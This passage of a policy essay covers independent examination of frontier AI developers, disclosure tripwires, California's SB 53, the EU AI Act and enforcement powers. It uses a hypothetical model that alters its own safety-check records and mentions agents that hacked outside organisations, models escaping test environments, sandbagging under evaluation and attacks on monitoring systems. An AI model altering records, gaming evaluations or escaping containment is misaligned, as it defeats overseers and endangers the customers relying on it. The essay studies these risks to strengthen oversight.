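| Redaction | Preset categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
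| Delay | Time for Anthropic to review drafts | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one |
| Veto | None | None over findings in general; staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Covers results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Termination | At Anthropic's discretion, according to Gyges | Pilot ends after four months | Pilot ends after six weeks; both sides intend a follow-up in early 2027 |

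The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging of these terms. A model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's own models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions. That is much better than sending them only to the managers responsible. But the committee is part of the organisation being examined, so it would be safer to send a copy to an outside authority too.

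Under Apollo Research's condition about conversations, if Marlow's engineer told an examiner about the doctored checks, the examiner could publish her account only if Marlow confirmed it or the examiner found the logs independently. The examiner could still announce that Marlow had refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. Transluce has a similar right and will publish a list of the access it requested, showing what OpenAI granted and refused. These rights let the public see what access a developer refused, though they don't force the developer to grant it.

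Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) and may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work. That work may be useful, but if Goodfire helps to fix a model, it will be badly placed to judge that model afterwards.

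### What METR saw and what the public could not

Anthropic judged in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

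Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way of discovering the mistake.

The reviewers wrote this review under older terms than those announced in October. They worked from the report alone, without employee-like access, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. But outsiders wouldn't know if a company had vetoed a harsher one, so published reviews can't show how often companies use a veto.

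METR went much deeper in its next assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, conducted around 15 interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or three times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers, which is a believable reason. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

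The two versions of the August report show what an examiner can learn through that trust. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic thought exceeding a factor of 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. It matters more that Anthropic sounded more confident in the public version than in the one the examiner saw.

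In May, METR (2026) found a smaller problem in Anthropic's previous risk report, where the company had counted a missing survey answer as negative. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners. Much of what those examiners write is also confidential, but they work for regulators that can give a bank orders. METR works for itself, not for a regulator, so evidence that Anthropic redacts may not reach any authority. A law could fix this without making trade secrets public by requiring that every unredacted report be sent to a state attorney general and a safety institute.

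### Accreditation as a route to capture

A clearinghouse needs some way to exclude incompetent or dishonest examiners, but whoever controls accreditation also decides who may conduct examinations. An established auditing firm could lobby for a rule that every auditor must have ten years' experience, which would exclude nearly everyone who understands frontier models. In credit rating, for example, the SEC began recognising particular agencies in 1975 and approved very few new ones. By the end of 2000, mergers had left only three recognised agencies.

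Industry can also gain inside access to the accrediting body. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers and inspects the firms that audit American public companies. KPMG, one of the largest, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff used the lists to revise their files for those audits. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on staff exams.

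Governments have their own reasons to interfere. The SEC can dismiss that board's members at will. It removed one chair in 2021 and asked another to resign in 2025, each time within months of a new president taking office. In AI, an administration that pushed out the head of its own testing institute over his ties to Anthropic could deny a licence to an examiner with similar ties. It could also license only firms that never test government systems.

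Legislators can limit these dangers by publishing the criteria, setting a deadline for decisions and letting rejected applicants go to court. Having several accrediting bodies that recognise each other's licences would help even more, perhaps with one run by a group of states and another abroad. Only licensed examiners should be able to demand access to a developer's records, but anyone should remain free to test a released model and publish the results.

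The shortage of qualified people makes it harder to keep examiners independent. METR is examining both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one scandal or lawsuit could interrupt oversight of two leading developers at once. If a clearinghouse had four accredited firms and two had recent ties to Marlow, only the other two would be eligible for the lottery, and Marlow could try to win over both.

Small teams can still achieve a lot. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. A single METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year. Charging five developers $20 million each per year would raise $100 million annually, enough to employ about 180 examiners at the median pay reported for Anthropic's engineers, before the cost of computers, though training the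 examiners would take longer than raising the money.

More examiners also give attackers more places to steal secrets from. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, although the key was for public models and METR believes it lost no sensitive information. Developers can fairly insist on tight security, and examiners who work on the developer's own machines hold less information that could be stolen. But security is the easiest excuse for excluding an examiner, so a developer that rejects one for that reason should have to explain its decision to the clearinghouse.

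### When the developer, the government or both are hostile

Today a hostile Marlow would not invite METR. It could hire a friendlier firm, show it the polished version of the model and publish the result. Under a compulsory clearinghouse, Marlow would have to hide the doctored checks from an examiner it had not chosen and whose fee was guaranteed, knowing that a second team might repeat the work. Marlow could still withhold the logs and claim they were irrelevant, so the examiner should be able to ask for raw records and speak to staff without a manager in the room. Examiners also need legal protection, since most whistleblower laws don't cover them.

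Private examiners are very useful if the federal government is hostile and Marlow is honest. The president can't dismiss METR's staff or cut off its donations with a memo, and Marlow can invite whomever it likes. A federal clearinghouse could weaken this independence, because a president who controlled it could assign a loyal firm or leave the budget unspent. Companies should therefore remain legally free to invite their own examiners alongside any official system. The government could still pressure Marlow to send the examiners away by threatening to cancel its contracts.

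When Marlow and the accrediting body work together, Marlow ends the examiner's access and the accrediting body withdraws her licence. The examiner knows about the doctored checks but has signed a confidentiality agreement. A better contract would let her announce that her access had ended, and would automatically send her unredacted findings to recipients that she and Marlow had named at the start. Without the automatic disclosure, the utilities would learn that an examiner had left Marlow but not why, unless a rule written before the dispute obliged Marlow to tell them.

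## Disclosure duties triggered by preset thresholds

A tripwire is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that creates a duty to disclose as soon as a model or a company meets it. The condition can be a test score, a count or a date. Unlike most of the incident-reporting duties in SB 53, this duty doesn't depend on somebody having died or been hurt. It also leaves less room for dispute. Without a tripwire, Marlow's lawyers could argue for months that the doctored checks aren't serious enough to disclose to the utilities, and an official who would like the matter to go away could agree with them.

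### The parts of a tripwire

A complete tripwire settles seven things before anybody knows the result. A law could settle them for Marlow like this:

| Part | Marlow's maintenance model |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Safety-check records that the model has altered |
| Threshold | One altered record |
| Who measures | An outside examiner, who compares the records each week with copies on a server the model can't reach |
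| Deadline | 72 hours after the comparison |
| Content | Both versions of the record, the model's version number and a list of customers using it |
| Recipients | The state attorney general, a safety institute and the utilities |
| If nobody confirms the result | After ten days without a completed comparison, Marlow must disclose as if the model had crossed the threshold |

SB 53 would require Marlow to judge whether the doctored checks demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk, while this rule only requires the examiner to see whether two copies of a record match. The rule would also help the engineer, because she could report an undisclosed mismatch as a violation of law.

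Someone still has to choose what to measure and what level triggers disclosure, so preset thresholds leave some discretion. But that choice comes before anyone knows whose model will cross the threshold, and companies have to lobby over a general rule that everyone can read. If officials decide case by case, a company in trouble can quietly ask for an exception.

The United States has already tried preset thresholds in banking. In the 1980s regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open, sometimes under pressure from members of Congress, and the delay added to the eventual losses. Congress responded in 1991 with fixed capital ratios that oblige regulators to act. They must normally put a bank into receivership within 90 days once its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office found that these rules had not prevented widespread losses in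 the financial crisis, largely because a bank's capital falls only after its loans have gone bad. A threshold should therefore use a quantity that changes early, which makes altered records a much better choice for Marlow than failed pumps.

The rule for unconfirmed results is the easiest to leave out. METR found that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, which neither confirmed nor ruled out a crossing. If a duty applies only to confirmed crossings, the developer always benefits from uncertainty, and a developer that controls the evidence can prolong it. Treating an unresolved result as a crossing by default gives the developer a reason to help resolve it.

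### Why the developer should not choose the tests

Most thresholds that matter for frontier models concern abilities, which are harder to measure than altered records. Suppose a law requires disclosure once a model scores 100 on a test of hacking skill. Marlow's new model would average 104 over a very large number of runs, so it is over the threshold. Scores on single runs vary randomly around that average, with a standard deviation of 5.

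The threshold is 4 points below the true score, or 4/5 = 0.8 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single test will score below the threshold and miss the crossing about 21% of the time.

If Marlow runs the test three times and reports the lowest score, it has to disclose only when all three runs reach 100. Each run does so with probability 0.79, so all three do with probability 0.79³, or about 0.49, and the crossing goes undisclosed 51% of the time. With ten runs, it would go undisclosed 91% of the time without Marlow falsifying any scores.

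The opposite rule, which requires only one score of 100 in three runs, would miss the crossing only about 1% of the time. But a model with a true score of 96 would then trigger a false alarm 51% of the time. Averaging the three runs works better because it reduces the standard deviation to 5/√3, or about 2.9. The test would then miss the model with a true score of 104 about 8% of the time and wrongly flag the one at 96 equally often.

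The party that has to disclose must not choose which result counts. An outside body should pick the test, the number of runs and the method of combining their results before the first run starts. The disclosing party should also have to register each run in advance. Otherwise, it could repeat the test until it scored below the disclosure threshold and call that the official attempt.

Averaging only reduces random error. If Marlow gave the model poor tools, so that its scores averaged 98, a single run would miss the threshold crossing 66% of the time and the average of three would miss it 76% of the time. The outside body therefore has to control the tools as well. A model might also hold back on its own. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) counts it as deception when a model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms.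 Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar for years, using software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over.

The Code asks developers to add a safety margin for errors of this kind. With the disclosure line at 95, a single run would miss the 104 model less than 4% of the time, but it would also flag the 96 model 58% of the time. That rate would be intolerable if crossing the line meant withdrawing the model, but it is acceptable if Marlow only has to send a notice.

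### California's quarterly summaries and changed frameworks

SB 53 has one scheduled duty. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including models the public never sees. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets, according to the California Legislature.

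A developer that wants to disclose less can propose yearly summaries and call that schedule reasonable. Because the duty is to summarise "any assessment", it could also argue that it has nothing to summarise if it assessed nothing. That argument is limited because the developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, and the state can penalise the developer for not following the framework.

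Hardly anyone would know if a summary never arrived. The emergency office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, and the public can't request them. The act's clause on passing reports to legislators and other agencies lists incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but not these summaries, and the office's annual report covers only incidents. California could publish when each summary was due and when it arrived, which would let outsiders notice a missing one without revealing any secrets.

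The act also lets each large developer set its own thresholds for dangerous abilities in its framework. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The 30 days allowed for publication are long enough for a developer to escape the rule. Suppose Marlow's framework forbids releasing a model that scores above 100, and its new model scores 104. Marlow could raise the limit to 110 on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that an unpublished limit has no effect, but the act doesn't say so. A safer rule would make developers publish a looser limit 60 days before it applies, and would hold any model already in training to the old limit.

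Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator who later obtained the full version could check whether the developer had redacted it honestly.

### Europe's notifications and its panel of experts

The simplest disclosure threshold in force is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the AI Office without delay, and within two weeks at most, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The two weeks can start before training ends, because the duty applies as soon as the developer knows that the model will exceed the threshold. A developer can estimate its computing needs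 from the hardware it has booked, so it can't easily claim surprise.

The Code adds thresholds based on abilities. For the main systemic risks, signatories must define measurable tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and estimate when they will reach the next. They must give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of confirming it. When they put a model on the market, they must also submit a Model Report that explains why its risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update the report. A developer therefore sets some of its own disclosure triggers at a time when it wants to look careful, and those triggers can bind it later.

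The deadlines leave developers room to delay. An update to the Model Report is due within "a reasonable amount of time", and the five business days for sending it start only once the company has confirmed it, which means approved it under its own procedures. Marlow could therefore hold back an awkward update by delaying its approval. The Code also requires developers to set trigger points during training, based on things like computing power or elapsed time, but reaching one requires only a quick evaluation, and the developer doesn't have to notify anyone. Developers must publish summarised versions of the reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

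The Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so it can miss incidents inside the laboratory. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. A threshold tied to a model's first internal use would avoid that question.

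The EU's scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model even if the developer has not raised a concern. The panel must suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Members can start preparing an alert at any time without being asked, but they need the support of a simple majority of the panel, according to EUR-Lex. That is 31 experts if the panel has its full 60 members. A third of the members can ask the AI Office to request documents from a developer, but the Office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

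The panel has some protection from industry but less from the Commission. Its members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one, and their declarations of interest are public, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports. However, the Commission appoints them for renewable two-year terms. After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, according to the text in RGPD's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*. It must tell the European AI Board, where the member states sit, about the measures it takes. Requiring it to explain within 30 days why it has taken no measures would be a small addition that made an alert much harder to ignore.

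The experts on the AI Act's scientific panel started work in June 2026. They have since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about every instance of a model breaching containment and whether it affected the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, describes this work and mentions no qualified alert. Five months is too short to conclude that the panel is timid, especially since its members first met in person that week.

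### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. This threshold was voluntary but demanding, since crossing it would have delayed the company as well as embarrassed it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

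Anthropic had serious reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. If the most careful company stops alone, its competitors decide how fast AI develops. Anthropic also argued that the science of testing had not produced answers clear enough for fixed thresholds, and that governments had been slow to act. In November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

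Chris Painter, METR's policy director, raised the most important objection for tripwires when he told Time that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Other critics reject the competitive argument. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

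Even if Anthropic's reasons were good, a promise of this kind gives outsiders little protection. The competitors, the uncertain tests and the absence of regulation were all foreseeable in 2023. They became decisive as the commitment came closer to constraining the company, which is when companies usually say that circumstances have changed. To its credit, Anthropic made the change openly. But SB 53 would not have prevented it, because the law lets a developer change its framework without anyone's approval as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

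A law can make thresholds harder to loosen without fixing them permanently. Marlow could still tighten its thresholds whenever it liked, but would need an outside body's consent to loosen one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which puts missing risk thresholds first among Britain's ten gaps, would leave such decisions to the government. An elected government can also loosen a threshold for bad reasons, but it would have to do so openly, as its own decision.

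### The waiting period in Amodei's plan

The plan Amodei published on November 30 would set a legal threshold. A company that had trained a model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially (quoted in full in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible. Developers would also have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.

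Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that this is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends and attributes the gap to competitive pressure and investors. Anthropic also postponed the start of training on its next model from November to January and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, which it alone judges.

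These waits would not slow AI development by much, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if the rule applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

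The wait is more valuable for oversight than those figures suggest, because it gives outsiders time to examine a model before it starts changing its successors. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks (77 days), which falls within the range Amodei proposes. Fourteen days would have been less than a fifth of that time. The examiner's deadline should therefore fall before the wait ends, and the wait should continue if the developer withheld something that kept the examiner from finishing.

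A statute would have to define "significantly greater". If a gain of 10 points on some index started the wait, Marlow could train three models in a row that each gained 8 points, for a total of 24, and never wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this, because the second model would then be 16 points ahead. Marlow could also avoid the wait by never declaring training finished, so the wait should start when anyone in the company first uses the model for research. The company should have to announce that date to the recipients of its incident reports.

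According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei would let states go further than a federal law in most areas. California could then require a notice at a smaller gain than the one Congress chose, which would limit the damage if an industry-friendly Congress set the federal threshold too high.

### Making governments publish or explain

Nearly all of these duties apply to companies rather than governments. A government that wants to hide a finding can usually do so by not publishing it. For example, when the American safety institute's publications were halted, outsiders could not point to an overdue report because no law had set a deadline.

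Congress lets the defence secretary stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an investigation on national security grounds, but the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must follow with reasons. When a special counsel finishes an investigation, Justice Department rules require the attorney general to tell Congress about any proposed step that the attorney general blocked. In March 2019, Attorney General William Barr wrote to Congress that there had been no such instances in Robert Mueller's investigation. If there had been any, he would have had to describe them or lie to Congress in writing.

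No American or British law applies this idea to an AI safety institute, and the following design extends it to one. The institute would have to publish a summary of each evaluation within 60 days. If anyone blocked publication, the director would have to tell the legislature within a week who had done so and on what legal ground, without revealing the finding. Every quarter, the director would also sign a statement giving the number of evaluations finished and published, and declaring that nobody outside the institute had delayed or altered one. Amodei similarly writes that government decisions to block models should follow a defined process and not be "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

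The absence of a quarterly statement would also be informative. Internet companies have used this method to alert users to secret government orders. In its 2014 transparency report, Reddit stated that it had never received a national security letter, a demand for user data that usually comes with a gag order. The next year's report omitted the sentence, and readers inferred that Reddit had received one.

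A missing statement is stronger evidence of suppression if the institute usually publishes on time. Suppose officials suppress a finding in 10% of quarters, and the director never signs in those quarters. If the statement is also missing for innocent reasons in 5% of the other quarters, suppression accounts for about 69% of missing statements (0.10 / 0.145). If innocent delays affect 40% of the other quarters, that share falls to 22%, and a minister can plausibly blame a printing delay. The statement should therefore be short enough to sign on time even when the institute's work is badly disrupted.

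A president could still order the director to sign a false statement. The director would have a strong reason to refuse, because it is a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement in a document that the law requires officials to send to Congress. The president could then install someone who would sign, and federal prosecutors also answer to the president. But the president would have to dismiss the director publicly and find a replacement willing to lie, whereas today a phone call is enough.

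### Old thresholds, false alarms and secrets

Any threshold that legislators set will become outdated. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a model trained with an eighth of SB 53's 10²⁶ operations would match one at today's threshold, but the law would not cover it. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It can only advise the legislature, and its review covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developers but not that of a critical safety incident. A better rule would let recommendations that tighten the threshold take effect automatically and require a vote on those that loosen it. Companies that no longer posed the risk could still ask for relief, but they would no longer benefit when the legislature failed to act.

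Developers will train models to do well, or badly, on a published test. Examiners can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, though this makes scores harder to compare between years. Because a company can influence case-by-case judgment with much less effort, the better response to gaming is to keep preset thresholds but use several measures, and to prefer plain facts, such as altered records, wherever they exist.

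False alarms would do harm if they led customers to stop reading the notices, so who is notified, and when, should depend on the quality of the evidence. A first threshold crossing could be reported to the attorney general and a safety institute, then retested within two weeks. The utilities would be told only if the retest confirmed the crossing or never took place. They should be told immediately about something as definite as an altered safety record.

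Security is the hardest of these problems. If a company announced that its model had become good at designing pathogens, thieves would know which company to target. In most cases the public needs to know only which threshold was crossed and when, and officials can receive the rest in confidence.

Some governments also want to keep the threshold secret. The American executive order of June 2026 told three agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process that sets the point at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. This secrecy has a reasonable justification, because a published hacking benchmark would show foreign intelligence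 services what the agency worries about. But if a favoured company's model came too close to the threshold, officials could move the threshold without anyone outside knowing. The agency could deposit each version of the benchmark with the congressional intelligence committees and publish its cryptographic hash. The public would then see that the benchmark had changed, and cleared members of both parties could ask why.

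### Tripwires against a hostile developer or government

If Marlow is hostile and the government is honest, Marlow will try to distort the measurement by running the test with poor tools, splitting one large improvement into three small ones, or keeping the logs from the examiner. A tripwire with an outside examiner and disclosure by default when results are unconfirmed prevents most of this, because withholding the logs would trigger disclosure. SB 53's duties prevent very little of it, since Marlow writes its own thresholds and proposes its own schedule.

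A hostile government can raise the threshold, classify it or leave the examiner's post empty. The default rule helps here too, because Marlow would have to disclose after ten days even without an examiner. The EU could be a useful second recipient, but the Code lets signatories redact a Model Report where national security law requires it, and the US government could use such a law to keep the relevant pages from the EU. Congress and the utilities would at least know from the missing quarterly statement that something was wrong.

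When the agency and Marlow work together, the agency can choose a friendly examiner who certifies a score of 98. A willing director would sign the required statement on time, so no missing statement would expose them. But if the law has fixed the threshold and published enough of the test, a university or a water utility can run it on the released model and announce that the score is 104. This wouldn't work for a model that Marlow used only internally, because outsiders wouldn't learn the score unless the engineer or her colleagues spoke up. Even with a released model, the university could prove that Marlow had exceeded the threshold but could not make anyone switch the model off.

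## Who can act on a warning

Suppose California's attorney general now holds both versions of a safety record that Marlow's model altered, and the state's emergency office agrees that the two differ. Neither office can simply order Marlow to withdraw the model. According to LawAI, SB 53 gives the emergency office no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

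A regulator can also have the power to act and not use it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. The agency could have grounded the aircraft, but it warned pilots and gave Boeing time to rewrite the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane one day after the crash, the EU after two days, and the United States after three.

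### Ways to force a correction

| Tool | Who starts it | Likely time | What they must prove | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine under SB 53 | California's attorney general | Months or years | A breach of the act | The attorney general, by not suing; Congress, by preemption |
| Order to fix or withdraw a model | A regulator with that power | Days or weeks | A serious fault in the model | The regulator's superiors; a judge |
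| Order to halt training or release | A regulator with that power | Days or weeks | That harm is likely | The regulator's superiors; a judge |
| Private lawsuit | Usually someone the model has harmed | Often years; days or weeks for a temporary order | Harm, its cause and the developer's legal fault | The developer, through an arbitration clause or a settlement |
| Court review of a passive agency | Someone whom the inaction harms | Months or years | That the law required the agency to act | Legislators, by making the duty optional |
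| Legislative inquiry | A committee | Weeks for a hearing; years for a new law | Nothing | The majority on the committee |

A fine works only if it costs the company more than obeying would. Suppose withdrawing the model would cost Marlow $10 million, and the attorney general has an even chance of winning SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. The expected fine for keeping the model on sale is then $500,000. The maximum would have to be $20 million for the expected fine to match the cost of withdrawal. A fine that grows daily is more effective. At $1 million a day and the same odds, the expected fine would reach $10 million on the twentieth day. The FRONTIER Act would set that rate for an unreported incident, and California could charge it for a serious fault that a developer knows about and doesn't fix.

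The attorney general also needs a violation to sue over. Marlow has committed one if it broke its own safety framework, but a developer whose framework promised less would be harder to sue. General law may help. California's unfair competition statute lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop an unlawful business practice, which could remove the model sooner than a fine would. But lawsuits take time to prepare. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face hack.

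### Orders to withdraw or stop a model

An order to withdraw a model is much faster than a lawsuit if the law already provides for such orders. EU law does, and California's Government Operations Agency has recommended an emergency shutdown power. In Britain, a company can currently go ahead with a model even when the public assessment of its safety differs from the company's own. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this missing "power to stop" among the ten gaps it identified, and warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action in such cases.

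A British order would also have limited reach. The committee notes that most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British order could stop a water company in Leeds from running Marlow's model, but it couldn't stop Marlow from training the next one in California. No order can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, so for open-weight models the power has to apply before release.

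Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7, 2026 under which NIST, the federal standards agency, would write safety standards for frontier models. Government and private testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Developers would have to report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

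The framework has no legislative text, and its enforcement is undecided. A committee aide told Roll Call that it might include civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Systems with dangerous abilities would face "heightened review and oversight", which could mean anything from minor extra review to a ban. If Congress enacted the standards with penalties but no power to withdraw a model, Marlow could still accept the penalties and keep its model available.

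Amodei's November plan goes further by letting the government block training that is too risky. An official can justify withdrawing Marlow's model by pointing to records it has altered, but to stop a training run, the official has to predict what an unfinished model will do. The prediction may be right, and the model could escape while the official waits for certainty. But a forecast is harder for a developer to refute than a claim about two copies of a record, and easier for a dishonest official to invent.

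Neither proposal will help Marlow's customers soon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) complained in June that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change completely, though he accepted that governments are usually right not to use their grave powers hastily. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses from January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), which should help Cantwell, but the president can veto any bill they pass.

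### Lawsuits against the developer

On the day Cantwell published her framework, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Private lawsuits are attractive as a defence against capture because a utility doesn't need a minister's permission to sue, and a company that has won over the regulator still has to persuade a judge.

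But people can normally claim damages only after they have suffered harm. If a pump fails and floods a street, the utility can sue, but it will have to show that Marlow's model caused the failure. The case may take two years or more to reach trial. The prospect of paying damages could make Marlow more careful beforehand, provided it can't shift the cost to someone else. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm. Marlow's contract might make the utility responsible for every maintenance decision and send any dispute to private arbitration.

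A utility can ask a judge for a temporary order before any pump fails. It would have to show that it will probably win and that, without the order, it would suffer harm before the case is decided that money could not repair. The altered records would be strong evidence if the utility had them, which is another reason to send them to customers as well as officials.

American environmental law offers a better model than damages. Under the Clean Water Act, people affected by pollution can sue a polluter for violating its permit, after giving 60 days' notice, and the court can order the polluter to stop. Any fine goes to the Treasury, so nobody sues just to collect it. An AI version could let customers and state attorneys general enforce a developer's safety duties when the regulator does nothing. It would need a much shorter notice period for urgent faults. The Clean Water Act also bars citizen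 suits while the government is diligently prosecuting its own case. A weak government case could therefore keep others out, as under the FRONTIER Act, so the utilities should be able to join the case and object to a poor settlement.

### Suing a passive agency

American courts rarely force a regulator to act against a company. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners sued to make the Food and Drug Administration stop states from using unapproved drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, since the agency has to choose how to spend its time and money. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), it added that a court can compel an agency only to take a specific action that the law requires.

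The wording of the duty therefore affects what a court can enforce. If a statute provides that the office "may" order Marlow to withdraw the model, a utility that sues over inaction will almost certainly lose. If it requires the office to decide within ten days and publish its reasons, a judge can enforce the deadline but can't dictate the decision. A hostile office can still refuse on the tenth day, but the utility can then challenge the written refusal as irrational, which is easier than challenging a failure to decide.

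Even a strong legal case can come too late to protect the people at risk. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency agreed to a petition to reconsider its limits on lead in household dust. Eight years later it still had not proposed a rule, and a federal appeals court ordered it to do so within 90 days. By then, children who had been toddlers when the agency accepted the petition were about ten.

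### What a legislative inquiry can force

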